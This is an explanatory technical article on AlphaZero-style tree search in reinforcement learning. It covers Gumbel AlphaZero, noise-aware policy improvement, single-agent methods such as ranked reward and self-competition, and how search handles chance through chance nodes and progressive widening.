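If the search runs two simulations, PUCT begins with the first action, which has the highest prior, and finds a value of 0. That visit halves the action's bonus, so the second action now has the highest score. PUCT tries it and also finds a value of 0. The agent earns 0 whichever of the two it picks, so the search has cut the agent's expected return from 0.2 to 0, even though both evaluations were exactly right.

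Training then reinforces the mistake, because the network learns to match visit proportions of ½, ½ and 0. Four simulations would have been enough here, because PUCT returns to the first action on the third simulation and tries the third action on the fourth.

AlphaZero's root noise sometimes leads the search to try a neglected action, but it does not restore the guarantee of policy improvement. It can also steer the search away from a good action that the network had already found.

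### The repair in Gumbel AlphaZero

Danihelka and colleagues at DeepMind changed the search so that even two simulations improve the policy on average. Their version, Gumbel AlphaZero, starts by drawing a random number *g*(*a*) for each action from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. It then ranks the actions by

$$g(a) + \log p(a).$$

The Gumbel distribution has the useful property that the top action in this ranking is a fair random draw from the prior. The top two are two draws without replacement, meaning that the same action can't come up twice, and so on. The search evaluates only these top actions. It then chooses among them by the highest

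$$g(a) + \log p(a) + \sigma(q(a)),$$

using the same random numbers as before. Here σ is any function that increases with *q*.

The proof that this works takes only a few lines. Without the last term, the winner would be a fair draw from the prior, with the prior's expected value. Adding σ(*q*) can replace that winner only with an action whose value is at least as high. This holds for every set of random numbers, so it holds on average:

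$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[q(A)\bigr] \;\ge\; \sum_a p(a)\,q(a),$$

where *A* is the action that the search finally chooses.

In the example with two simulations, the two sampled actions include the third one 49% of the time. With Danihelka and colleagues' settings, the search then almost always chooses it, so the expected return rises from 0.2 to about 0.49 instead of falling to 0.

When evaluations are noisy, evaluating each action once is not enough, so Gumbel AlphaZero uses sequential halving at the root. With 200 simulations, it might sample 16 actions, divide about 50 simulations among them, keep the better half, and repeat with eight, four and then two actions, using about 50 simulations each time. PUCT, by contrast, is designed to make good choices throughout the search. This is unnecessary at the root, because bad moves do no harm in a simulation and only the final choice matters.

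The training target changes too. The search has values for the actions it visited, and it fills in the others with an estimate of the value of the current state. These are the completed action values. The new target is proportional to

$$p(a)\,\exp\bigl(\sigma(q_{\text{completed}}(a))\bigr).$$

In the example, suppose the search has tried the first two actions and found both to be worth 0, while the network correctly values the state at 0.2. The third action gets 0.2 as its completed value, which is higher than the others, so its probability rises although the search never tried it. This is sound because if the likely actions are worse than the average, the remaining ones must be better.

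The guarantee assumes that the action values are correct, but in practice they are averages of a neural network's estimates. Rietsch, Dubey and colleagues (2024) mention the same condition in *Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning*, which uses Gumbel AlphaZero to design quantum circuits. The guarantee also covers only the choice of action, not whether the network learns the improvement correctly.

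The repair made a large difference when searches were short. On a 9 × 9 Go board, the original MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, whereas the Gumbel version learned with two. On Ms. Pac-Man, the original failed with four or fewer and the Gumbel version learned with two. With 400 simulations per move, the Gumbel version did at least as well as the original on full-size Go and about as well on chess. The flaw therefore probably did little harm in DeepMind's chess and Go runs, which used 800 simulations per move. It matters more when computation is scarce or there are thousands of possible actions.

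### What happens when the values are noisy

If ten moves are equally good and the search's estimate of each is off by a random amount, the move with the highest estimate is the one with the most favourable error. Moving all the probability to it gains nothing. If one move is in fact better and the network already slightly favours it, moving all the probability to another move because of such an error makes the policy worse.

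Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, published in October, treat this as a problem of decision-making under uncertainty. They start from the advantage of an action, which is its value minus the average value under the current policy. Their new policy is

$$\pi'(a) \;\propto\; \pi(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2(a)}\cdot\hat A(a)\right).$$

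Here Â is the estimated advantage, σ² is the variance of its error, β sets how strongly the new policy should stay close to the old one, and τ is roughly how large the researchers expect true advantages to be. If an action's error variance equals τ², its advantage counts half as much as it would without error, and if the variance is 3τ², a quarter as much.

Gumbel AlphaZero also gives its values more weight as the search goes on, but it uses the same weight for all the actions in a position, based on the number of visits to the most visited one. So the value of an action tried once counts as much as the value of one tried a hundred times. Oren and colleagues estimate the variance separately for each action, assuming that it is inversely proportional to the number of visits.

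Both versions were trained on 9 × 9 Go with 64 simulations per move and five training runs each. The new rule was 108 Elo points stronger on average. Adding a network output that predicts the value of each action, including those the search hasn't visited, widened the lead to 277 points but made ordinary Gumbel AlphaZero weaker. The predictions for single actions were noisier than those for positions, and only the new rule took the extra noise into account.

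The evidence for chess is more limited, because Oren and colleagues did not train a chess program with the new rule. They compared different searches using the same set of networks, trained with Gumbel AlphaZero. With the added output, the new rule was the strongest at every search length from 8 to 256 simulations, in both chess and 9 × 9 Go. Without that output, it did not consistently match the old rule at 8 and 24 simulations, perhaps because the team had chosen the new rule's settings for 64.

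The derivation assumes that errors are independent and average zero, and the proof that the method converges to the best policy also requires the errors to shrink to zero. Oren and colleagues tested their rule with biased values on small grid mazes, where it still came first but by a smaller margin. Visit counts cannot reveal the network's bias towards a whole class of positions, and this is one way a search can settle into a trap.

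### Lookahead as a Newton step

Danihelka and colleagues refer readers to the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas for a fuller treatment of policy iteration. His books include *Lessons from AlphaZero for Optimal, Model Predictive, and Adaptive Control* (2022). Bertsekas interprets lookahead at decision time as one step of Newton's method for solving the Bellman equation. Newton's method replaces an equation's curve with its tangent line at the current guess, then uses the line's solution as the next guess, which is often much closer to the equation's solution.

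Consider someone who owns a machine and decides every day how hard to run it. Running it hard earns 10 and breaks it for good with probability 0.5. Running it gently earns 3 and breaks it with probability 0.1. The value *V* of a working machine satisfies

$$V = \max\,(10 + 0.5V,\; 3 + 0.9V).$$

Each action gives a straight line, and the right side of the equation equals the higher line at each point. Always running the machine hard is worth 20, because 20 = 10 + 0.5 × 20. Always running it gently is worth 30, the best possible value.

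Suppose the owner wrongly believes that a working machine is worth 18. Looking one day ahead, she compares 10 + 9 = 19 with 3 + 16.2 = 19.2 and runs it gently. She has picked the line that is higher at her guess, and the value of always running the machine gently is the point where that line satisfies the equation. Going from her guess to that value is exactly a Newton step. Her estimate was off by 12, but the resulting policy is optimal. If she had instead kept putting her estimate back into the right side of the equation, it would have risen to 19.2, then 20.28 and so on, and after ten rounds it would still have been off by about 4.

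One reason AlphaGo Zero was so much stronger with search than without it is that training supplies a rough estimate of the value function, and the lookahead corrects much of the remaining error when the program chooses a move. Engineers have long worked this way in model predictive control, where a controller plans a few steps ahead with a model of, say, a chemical plant, carries out the first step and then plans again.

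A Newton step can still produce a poor policy if the value estimate is poor. If the owner thinks the machine is worth 10, she compares 15 for running it hard with 12 for running it gently and runs it hard, which is worth only 20. If she then learns that value and looks ahead again, she switches to running it gently. Looking further ahead also helps. She makes the right choice with any estimate above 17.5 if she looks one day ahead, above 15 if she looks two days ahead, and above 10 if she looks three. Oren and colleagues prove a related result for policies that can change only in a limited set of states. Solving the smaller decision problem made up of those states, with the old policy's values at its edges, is at least as good as changing one action and then returning to the old policy.

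The owner checked every action and calculated the averages exactly. Monte Carlo tree search does neither, so it takes only an approximate Newton step. The approximation can be bad, as in the example with two simulations.

The argument is also stronger without an opponent. With one agent, the Bellman equation contains only maximisation, so the line for any fixed choice never rises above the curve, and an exact Newton step never produces a worse policy than the one whose values it started from. In chess, the equation also contains minimisation over the opponent's replies, and this guarantee no longer holds if both sides change their policies at once.

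## What changes when there is one agent and no opponent?

With one agent, the search looks for the best action in every state and doesn't have to work out an opponent's replies. Expert iteration needs no second player, so it carries over unchanged. The agent still produces its own training data, but without self-play it no longer faces an opponent that improves at the same rate. Much of the work on single-agent versions of AlphaZero tries to make up for the loss of that opponent.

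### The single-agent loop

Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, write out the loop as follows:

1. Search from the current state, draw an action from the visit counts and carry it out.
2. Store the state, the search probabilities and the reward, and repeat until the episode ends.
3. Compute the return from each state in the episode.
4. Train the network to predict the search probabilities and the return, then play more episodes.

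The training loss is the same as AlphaZero's, except that the return replaces the game result *z*. *PolarZero* (2025), which uses Gumbel AlphaZero to design components of error-correcting codes, makes the same substitution.

The backup step changes in two small ways. The sign of the value no longer flips from one level of the tree to the next, because the same agent makes every decision. The search also adds up any rewards received along the way. Suppose that in one simulation the gambler makes the safe bet and wins 1 unit, and the network values her new state at 0.9. The search then adds 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 to the total for the safe bet.

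### Rewards without a natural scale

PUCT adds an average value to an exploration bonus, which works only if the two are of similar size. In chess they are, because values lie between −1 and 1. If the average values of moves A, B and C in the PUCT example were 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2 dollars, converting them to cents would make them 10, 30 and −20, while the bonuses would stay at about 0.25. B's average would then be 20 higher than A's. If the averages and *c* = 1.25 stayed the same, the search would not return to A until it had made about 86,000 visits.

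Dividing by the highest possible score would solve this, but somebody would have to know that score for each new problem. MuZero instead uses the values it has already found. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replace *Q* in the PUCT rule with

$$\bar Q(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}},$$

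where the minimum and maximum run over the whole tree so far. If B and C hold the extremes, then A, B and C score 0.6, 1 and 0, whether the gambler counts in dollars or cents. This is min-max normalisation, and according to *Beyond Games*, several teams recommend it.

Min-max normalisation has trouble with near-ties. If every value in the tree lies between 0.500 and 0.502, normalisation stretches that gap to the full range from 0 to 1, and the search commits to an action whose lead may be noise. *Single-Agent Optimization Through Policy Iteration Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) suggests taking the minimum and maximum from actual rewards instead of averages, which widens the range. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) sets a floor of 0.01 on the denominator, so the two extremes in the example end up 0.2 apart instead of 1. However, a fixed floor makes the search slightly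 dependent on the scale of the rewards again, since 0.01 is a different amount in dollars than in cents.

Large scores also upset the balance between the network's two training errors, and scores in Atari video games range from single digits to hundreds of thousands. MuZero therefore compresses each return *x* before the network learns to predict it:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\bigl(\sqrt{|x|+1} - 1 + 0.001x\bigr).$$

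A return of 100 becomes about 9 and a return of 10,000 about 109. The network also predicts a probability for each whole number from −300 to 300 instead of a single value, because Schrittwieser and colleagues found this more stable.

Finally, an Atari game can last 30 minutes, which is a long time to wait for a result. Rewards from the distant future also say little about any one action. MuZero uses a bootstrapped return, which counts the rewards of the next *n* steps and then substitutes the search's own estimate ν for everything after them:

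$$z_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}.$$

For Atari, the target uses *n* = 10 steps of reward and a discount factor γ of 0.997. It is less noisy than a full return, but if the network's value estimate is wrong, the error becomes part of the target the network trains on.

With these changes, MuZero reached a median score of 2,041% across 57 Atari games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and human testers score 100%.

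### What a well-matched opponent provides

On one of the 57 games, *Montezuma's Revenge*, MuZero scored exactly 0, against 4,753 for the human testers. The player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, so an agent that starts at random sees nothing but zeros, and no rescaling can turn a column of zeros into a lesson. (DeepMind's Agent57, which does not use tree search, passed the human score in 2020.)

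Self-play rarely lacks wins to learn from, because every decisive game has a winner and a loser, however badly both sides play. Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Ranked Reward* that every action leads to a win against a much weaker opponent and to a loss against a much stronger one, so the agent can't learn from the result which actions were better. A copy of the current program is always about the right strength, and the training games get harder as the program improves. Plaat describes this progression from easy to hard as a natural curriculum.

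The opponent also magnifies small improvements. In the packing problem that Laterre and colleagues studied, a perfect solution scored 1.0 and the next best 0.96. A network that predicts 0.98 for both has a squared error of only 0.0004, so the training signal for separating them is weak. In chess, an equally small difference in skill can decide the game, which is then scored +1 or −1.

### Ranked reward

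Laterre and colleagues replaced the missing opponent with the agent's own recent record. Their test problem was to pack a set of boxes into a container with as little surface as possible. The raw score is the surface of an ideal cube divided by the surface of the container that the agent needed, and it arrives only when the last box is in place. The program keeps its last 250 scores, finds a chosen percentile among them, *r* with the subscript α, and converts each new score *r* into a win or a loss:

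$$z = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } r > r_\alpha \text{ or } r = 1,\\ -1 & \text{if } r < r_\alpha,\\ \pm 1 \text{ at random} & \text{if } r = r_\alpha < 1. \end{cases}$$

The network trains on *z*, and the search uses it as the value of a finished packing.

Suppose the program keeps only eight scores and sets the threshold at their 75th percentile, which here is the sixth-lowest score. Early in training, the scores are 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.94, so the threshold is 0.88. Later they are 0.88, 0.90, 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.96, so the threshold rises to 0.96.

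| New score | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | Loss | Loss |
| 0.88 | Coin toss | Loss |
| 0.94 | Win | Loss |
| 0.96 | Win | Coin toss |
| 1.00 | Win | Win |

A packing that scores 0.94 earns +1 at first and −1 later. Scores of 0.96 and 1.00 differ by only 0.04, but their average targets are now 0 and 1. The coin toss matters because an agent that always scored 0.96 would otherwise earn +1 every time without improving.

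The percentile sets how strong the imaginary opponent is. At the 50th percentile, the agent wins about half of its games, so mediocre packings often count as wins. At the 90th, it wins one in ten, which leaves few successes to learn from. The 75th percentile worked best in training on ten boxes, but the 50th was usually better on new problems without search.

The gain over training on the raw score depended on the problem. With ten boxes in three dimensions, the network scored 0.90 with the 50th or 75th percentile and 0.81 with the raw score. In two dimensions, it scored 0.95 with the 50th percentile and 0.94 with the raw score, while the 75th percentile did slightly worse than the raw score. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, found perfect packings of ten boxes within five minutes but sometimes had difficulty finding any valid packing of larger sets. All the test sets came from cutting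 up a square or cube, so a packing without gaps always existed, which is rarely true of real cargo.

Ranked reward can compare packing scores from different sets of boxes, so an excellent packing of an awkward set may count as a loss. Self-play in chess avoids this problem because both players share one game. The problem did little harm in the packing experiments because the sets were about equally hard. It can't arise in Morpion Solitaire, a pencil-and-paper game that always starts from the same pattern. *Tackling Morpion Solitaire with AlphaZero-like Ranked Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Preuss and colleagues, 2020) applied ranked reward to this game without any other adaptation and reached 67 moves. The best human result was 68, though an earlier search program had reached 82 with a great deal of computation.

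When problems vary in difficulty, one remedy is to rank each result only against other results on the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) does this for programs that have to run fast, ranking a new program's running time on each test against a set of reference times for that test. Unlike ranking against the agent's own past results, this requires reference solutions.

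### Playing against a past version

*Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* (Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues, 2023) turns the single-agent problem into a two-player game. The players start with identical copies of the problem and take turns, each working only on its own copy. One is the learner, which searches before every move. The other is the best past version of the network, which plays its top choice without searching. The player with the better final solution wins. The value network takes both unfinished solutions as input and predicts which player will win, so it doesn't have to predict a score.

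Pirnay and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the learner's actions don't affect the opponent's copy of the problem, so subtracting the opponent's expected score from the learner's changes the value of every action by the same amount. An action that is better than average in the game is therefore better than average in the original problem.

Tests of the idea covered finding short round trips through a set of cities and scheduling jobs on machines. The table gives the percentage by which each solution was longer than the best known one. The program that plays against its past self used half as many simulations as the others.

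| What the value network predicts | 50 cities | 100 cities | 15 jobs, 15 machines | 30 jobs, 20 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The final score | 6.4 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 34.4 |
| A bootstrapped return, 20 steps ahead | 4.0 | 17.7 | 66.0 | 114.6 |
| Whether it will beat a past version's score | 5.7 | 44.4 | 17.8 | 222.1 |
| Who is ahead in the game | 1.6 | 3.2 | 18.4 | 30.6 |

Bootstrapping improved results on the city-routing problems but made them much worse on the scheduling problems. Training the agent to beat a single past score, even one from the same problem, worked on the smaller scheduling task and failed on the larger one. Only the game did reasonably well on all the problems. These results come from one training run per method, but the game also came first in shorter runs on three of the smaller problems, with four random seeds each. Specialised solvers still do better on both kinds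 of problem.

All of these problems are deterministic. When chance is involved, training on wins and losses can change the agent's objective. Suppose the gambler with two turns left counts a gain of 2 units or more as a win and anything less as a loss. Playing safe and then risky has the highest expected gain, 1.8 units, but wins only half the time. Playing safe, then safe again if the first bet paid off and risky if it didn't, wins 74% of the time but gains only 1.64 units on average. An agent trained on wins and losses would learn the second policy. Pirnay and colleagues' argument holds for the difference between the two scores, but their program trains only on the sign of that difference.

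### Video compression

The best-known practical use of self-competition is in compressing YouTube videos. For each frame, the encoder needs a number from 0 to 255 that sets how strongly to compress it. Compressing less keeps more detail but uses more data, and the whole video has a limit on its bitrate, the amount of data per second. A program that spends too much on a quiet opening has too little left for the action at the end. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, state the objective as

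$$\max\ \text{quality of the encoded video} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{bitrate} \le \text{target}.$$

They measured quality by how closely the pixels match the original, a measure called PSNR.

The usual way to handle such a limit is to subtract a penalty proportional to the excess, with a weight that is adjusted during training. But a weight that suits a video of a talking head is wrong for a football match. When Mandhane and colleagues tried this with MuZero, the encoded videos needed on average 256% more data than those from libvpx, the standard open-source encoder, for the same quality. They had found this version hard to tune, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

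Their own method needs no price. For every pair of video and target bitrate, the program keeps a running average of the quality it has achieved and of the amount by which it has exceeded the limit. It scores a new encoding as follows:

- If the new encoding or the average exceeds the limit, the new one wins if its excess is no larger than the average.
- If both are within the limit, the new one wins if its quality is at least as high.

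The comparison starts with the limit, so better quality cannot make up for exceeding the limit by more. The agent trained on 20,000 short clips, with 200 simulations per decision in MuZero's learned model. In the final test it skipped the search and used the network's top choice, because encoding has to be fast.

On 3,062 five-second clips, the agent needed 4.72% less data than libvpx for the same quality. A variant that was also rewarded for using less data when it could not improve quality saved 6.28%. The savings were smaller under other quality measures. On VMAF, which aims to match what viewers notice, they were 0.53% and 1.88%. The agent had trained on PSNR, so the drop is not very surprising, but viewers probably gained less than the larger figures suggest.

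The agent also kept to the limit better. Libvpx exceeded it in 64% of cases and the agent in 20%, and the agent went more than 5% over in only 2%. In one clip with a scene change near the end, the agent had saved enough data for the last frames, while libvpx had run out. The limit is still a soft one, however, because the agent exceeds it in a fifth of cases. The method also has to encode each video several times at each target bitrate to get meaningful averages, which takes a lot of computation with a large training set.

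DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4% on the part of YouTube's live traffic that used the system.

### When the environment does not wait

A chess position stays the same while the program thinks, but a Tetris piece keeps falling. An agent that searches longer chooses better actions but carries them out later, when the state may have changed so that they no longer make sense.

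Muppidi and colleagues trained a small network, the gate, to decide how long to search. They started with a frozen AlphaZero-style planner for each game. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the gate chooses a budget of one, two, three or four frames, and the planner runs 32 simulations per frame. With a budget of four, the agent plays quick actions straight from the planner's network for three frames, then plays the action selected by a 128-simulation search on the fourth. The search includes those quick actions in its simulations, so it plans for the state in which its chosen action will take effect. The number of simulations per frame is fixed, so the gate decides only how to divide them among decisions.

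The gate learns from the game's own rewards, without any artificial penalty for thinking. Over 100 episodes per game, it beat the best fixed budget each time:

| Game | Best fixed budget | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.9 | 16.5 |
| Speed Hex | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The last two are two-player games in which searching uses up the player's clock, and the figures are average scores in head-to-head matches.

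The gate learned different behavior in different games. In Tetris, it acts at once on a nearly empty board and searches longer as the board fills up. In Pac-Man, it acts at once when a ghost is close and searches longest when the ghosts are far away. Longer search is therefore not always the right response to danger, because sometimes there is no time for it.

In a test where one graphics card ran the game continuously while another ran the search, scores at nine frames per second stayed close to those in simulation. However, the slowest type of card missed deadlines at the highest frame rates.

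The choice of planner seems to matter at least as much as the gate. When every search took four frames, Tetris planners trained with different delays scored from 3.6 to 69.0. Muppidi and colleagues did not train the planner and the gate together. Their method also needs an exact simulator, because the search has to predict where the quick actions will lead.

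## How does the search deal with chance?

A simulator can be exact even when a game involves dice. The rules of backgammon give the probability of every roll and the legal moves that follow it, so a program can simulate any number of possible continuations, although it can't know which one will happen. AlphaZero's search tree contains only moves, so it has to be extended to include dice rolls.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions. Action A always leads to a position worth 0.4. Action B leads to a position worth 0.6 with probability 0.9 and to a loss, worth −1, with probability 0.1. B is worth

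$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.44,$$

so it is slightly better than A, and a good search should arrive at the same figure.

### Decision nodes and chance nodes

The usual solution is to build the tree from two kinds of node. At a decision node, the agent chooses an action, and the search follows the PUCT rule as before. At a chance node, the environment determines the outcome, and the search samples one according to its true probability. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, 2022) describes a tree that alternates between the two, with a decision node at the root.

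A chance node stands for an afterstate, the situation after the agent has acted and before the random event occurs. In backgammon, this is the board after one player has moved and before the other rolls. In the example, choosing B leads to an afterstate worth 0.44, and the draw then leads to a state worth 0.6 or −1.

The backup hardly changes. Each simulation that takes B draws one outcome and adds its value to B's total. If the search has tried B 100 times and drawn the loss 10 times, the total is 90 × 0.6 − 10 = 44 and the average is 0.44. The program doesn't have to multiply by the probabilities, because it draws each outcome roughly in proportion to its probability.

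This works only if the search cannot choose the outcome. If the program applied PUCT at chance nodes too, it would treat the two outcomes as moves and send almost every simulation to the better one, so B's average would climb towards 0.6. The planner would still correctly pick B in this example, but if A were worth 0.5, it would wrongly pick B, which is worth only 0.44. Minimax would instead undervalue B because it treats chance as an opponent. It would value B at −1 and prefer A even if A were worth −0.9.

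### Planning without seeing the dice

Computer games take their random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and a program that has the seed can compute every "random" event in advance. A search on an exact copy of the game, including the generator, would compute whether B was about to succeed. It would choose B if so and A if not, and earn 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 on average, more than any player without the seed could.

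Hidden randomness is a practical problem in research on Slay the Spire, a card game for one player. The player fights a series of battles, adds cards to a deck along the way, and loses the whole game if their health runs out. The game shuffles the deck before the player draws from it, so the order is already fixed but still uncertain to the player. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) describes an agent for the sequel, Slay the Spire 2. It separates results in which an agent can read the random seed from results in which the agent knows only what a human player would see, as its own agent does. The program sorts the undrawn cards before showing them to the network, which hides their order, and its search generates new random outcomes instead of reading the game's hidden ones.

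The search also has to choose one action across all the redrawn games. If it solved each game separately, with full knowledge of its cards, and then averaged the answers, it would get 0.58 again.

*Learning to Play Stochastic Two-player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2023) describes a program that draws every dice roll before a training game starts, which makes the game deterministic, so an ordinary search can handle it. The program draws new rolls for each game with the probabilities of real dice, so over many games the network learns the weighted average for each chance node. The training data include the chance nodes that the searches passed through as well as those reached in the game. Without the nodes from the searches, a risky move would enter the data mostly when it was about to succeed, and the network would overrate it.

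### How chance uses up the simulations

At a chance node, the search has to divide its simulations among all the outcomes, because it can't ignore unlucky ones the way it can ignore bad moves at a decision node.

Suppose a search always gives half its visits to the best move it has found. In a game without chance, 800 simulations put 400 visits on the best move and 200 on the best reply, and the main line gets about nine moves deep. In backgammon, the 400 visits to the best move are spread over 21 different rolls. A roll of two different numbers has a probability of 1/18, so it gets about 22 visits, and the best reply to it gets 11. Any particular second roll then gets less than one visit. Exhaustive search doesn't solve the problem either. According to Schrittwieser, the Grandmaster setting of GNU Backgammon, a strong conventional program, examines several million positions to look only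 three turns ahead.

The problem is even worse for a reservoir manager if rainfall can take any value. The simulator never produces the same amount of rain twice, so every simulation that repeats an action creates a new state, and no state is visited twice. As *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017) explains, the tree then never grows below its first layer of states, however many simulations the program runs.

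### Enumerating, sampling and progressive widening

When a chance event has few outcomes, a program can add all of them to the tree at once. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information* (2026) describes this variant, in which the search never evaluates a chance node itself. It also describes one that adds a single new node per simulation, either a chance node or a decision node. For action B, adding both outcomes gives exactly 0.44 after two evaluations. A single random draw is typically 0.48 away from that average, so it takes 576 draws to bring the typical error down to 0.02, half the gap between A and B.

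In backgammon, adding every dice outcome to the search tree takes 21 evaluations per move, so a budget of 800 evaluations covers only 38 moves. When there are infinitely many outcomes, adding them all is impossible.

Progressive widening is a compromise. It limits the number of different outcomes that the tree may hold below a chance node to

$$m = k N^{\alpha}, \qquad k > 0,\; 0 < \alpha < 1,$$

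where *N* is the number of visits to the node, and the programmer sets *k* and α. While the node holds fewer outcomes than this, a simulation draws a new one from the simulator. Otherwise it returns to one already in the tree. With *k* = 1 and α = 0.5, the tree holds one outcome after the first visit, 10 after 100 visits and 20 after 400. By then each outcome has had 20 visits on average, enough for the search to examine what could follow it.

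When a simulation reuses an existing outcome, it samples from the outcomes already at the node in proportion to their probabilities, according to *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (2013). If a backgammon chance node so far holds only the rolls six-one (probability 1/18) and double six (1/36), the search picks six-one two-thirds of the time.

Coulom introduced progressive widening for moves in 2007, with a limit that grew with the logarithm of the visits. In 2011, Couëtoux and colleagues made the limit grow as a power of the visits instead. *A0C* (2018) adopted this to give AlphaZero continuous actions, such as how hard to push, where the search can't try every possibility. But limiting actions alone doesn't help if the same action keeps leading to new states, so Couëtoux and colleagues had also limited outcomes, which is called double progressive widening.

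The search gains this depth by averaging over fewer outcomes, which makes its estimates noisier. If the values of the possible outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5, an average over 20 of them is typically off by 0.11, even when the search knows each value exactly. Averaging over 400 different outcomes would reduce the error to about 0.025, but the search would have visited each one only once. The error shrinks as the search continues, because the limit on outcomes keeps rising. If α is set to 0, the number of outcomes is fixed and the error from sampling them never goes away.

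No known rule gives the right setting for every problem. *BetaZero* (2023), which adapts AlphaZero to problems where the agent can't observe the full state, tested many combinations of *k* and α. On a task where the agent must work out its own position from noisy measurements, the results depended heavily on the widening of outcomes. A fixed number of outcomes was good enough in some cases, but widening did better in others.

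### Merging states and reusing afterstates

Many chance branches lead to the same state. There are 30,240 ordered ways to draw five cards from a deck of ten, but only 252 different hands. If the deck holds five copies of one card, four of another and one of a third, those 252 hands reduce to 10 distinct ones. A program that merges equivalent draws and adds their probabilities gets the same answer from a much smaller tree.

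Actions can also create duplicate states, since playing two cards in either order often has the same result. Chess programmers call these transpositions. When a program stores each state once and lets several paths lead to it, the tree becomes what *Unveiling Interesting Insights* (2025) calls a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links without loops. Every simulation that passes through the shared state can then improve the estimate for each action that leads there. Sharing is safe because of the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends on the current state and later actions, not on the path taken to reach that state.

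Some algorithms also group nodes that are only similar, on the same level of the tree, and pool their visits and returns. This gives each estimate more data but can bias it if the nodes differ in value. Pooling also gives actions in the same group identical scores, so the search needs another way to choose between them. *Investigating Intra-Abstraction Policies For Non-exact Abstraction Algorithms* (Schmöcker, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn, 2025) reports that earlier programs picked at random without anyone noticing that this was a choice, and that several other rules did better in most of the environments and settings tested.

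Open-loop search goes further and ignores states altogether. It keeps its averages by sequence of actions, so all the results of a first bet share one node. This keeps the tree small, but the plan can't change with the outcome of a bet. The gambler who counts a gain of 2 units or more as a win can win 74% of the time, but only if she chooses her second bet according to how the first turned out. The best fixed sequence is to play safe twice, which wins 64% of the time. That sequence starts with the right bet, so an open-loop search would still find it, and she could search again before the second. But the search undervalues any position whose main advantage is that the player can respond to events.

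Another way afterstates save work is that the value a network learns for an afterstate already averages over the chance outcomes that could come next. In backgammon, one evaluation can then replace 21. TD-Gammon relied on this when it scored the board after each legal move. Afterstates also recur more often than complete pairs of states and actions, because different rolls and moves can produce the same board. The saving depends on the accuracy of the network's estimate, so the search still samples some rolls below the afterstates that look promising.

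### Noisier results to learn from

Better search does not remove chance from the training data. When the agent takes action B, the result it learns from is 0.6 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise. The best possible prediction is the average result, 0.44, and its squared error averages 0.23 however long training goes on. Results in chess vary less as both sides improve, but in games of chance the noise remains even with perfect play.

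The noise makes small improvements hard to detect. If picking one card instead of another raises the chance of winning a run from 60% to 62%, it would take about 4,800 runs with each card for the difference in win rates to reach twice its standard error. A run with the Defect, one of the characters in Slay the Spire 2, involves about 800 decisions, and most of the reward comes from beating bosses and winning the run. Chen and colleagues conclude that the outcome of a single run is weak evidence about the decisions in it.

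One remedy is to train the value network partly on the search's average instead of the final result. After 400 visits to B, that average is typically off by 0.024, compared with 0.48 for a single result. However, as with MuZero's bootstrapped returns, the network's own errors then enter its training data.

Chen and colleagues reduced the noise differently. During training, they gave the part of the network that predicts the return hidden information, such as the actual order of the deck and the coming enemies, so that it can attribute a bad result to a bad draw. The part that chooses actions never receives this information. This mismatch can bias training, and they did not measure by how much.

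### Tetris Block Puzzle

*Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (Wang, Guo et al., 2026) uses an AlphaZero-style program to find out which versions of a puzzle game are hardest. The player chooses one of several blocks and places it on an 8 × 8 grid without rotating it. A completed line disappears and earns one point, and a random new block replaces the one placed. The afterstate is the grid after the placement, before the new block appears.

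The stochastic Gumbel AlphaZero algorithm chooses actions at the root as Gumbel AlphaZero does and adds chance nodes to the tree. The network predicts the probability of each chance outcome and the value of each afterstate, and the search samples outcomes according to those probabilities. Training ran for 500 iterations on a machine with four older graphics cards. Games ended at 6,750 points so that they could not go on forever.

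| Blocks to choose from | Average score at the end of training | Iterations until scores stayed at the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | Never |
| 2 | 4,126 | 160 |
| 3 (the normal rules) | 6,544 | 61 |

With three blocks, the program came within about 3% of the limit, so the experiment can't show how much better it might have become. With one block, the player has no choice of what to place and depends entirely on the next draw.

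The team also showed the player some of the coming blocks, so the next few chance events were known in advance. With this preview but only one block to choose from, scores rose slowly and levelled off at about 5,000. Having more blocks to choose from generally helped more than seeing further ahead. Adding larger, five-square blocks made the game harder, especially the T-shaped one. With two blocks to choose from, no preview and two of these shapes added, the program's scores never settled at the maximum.

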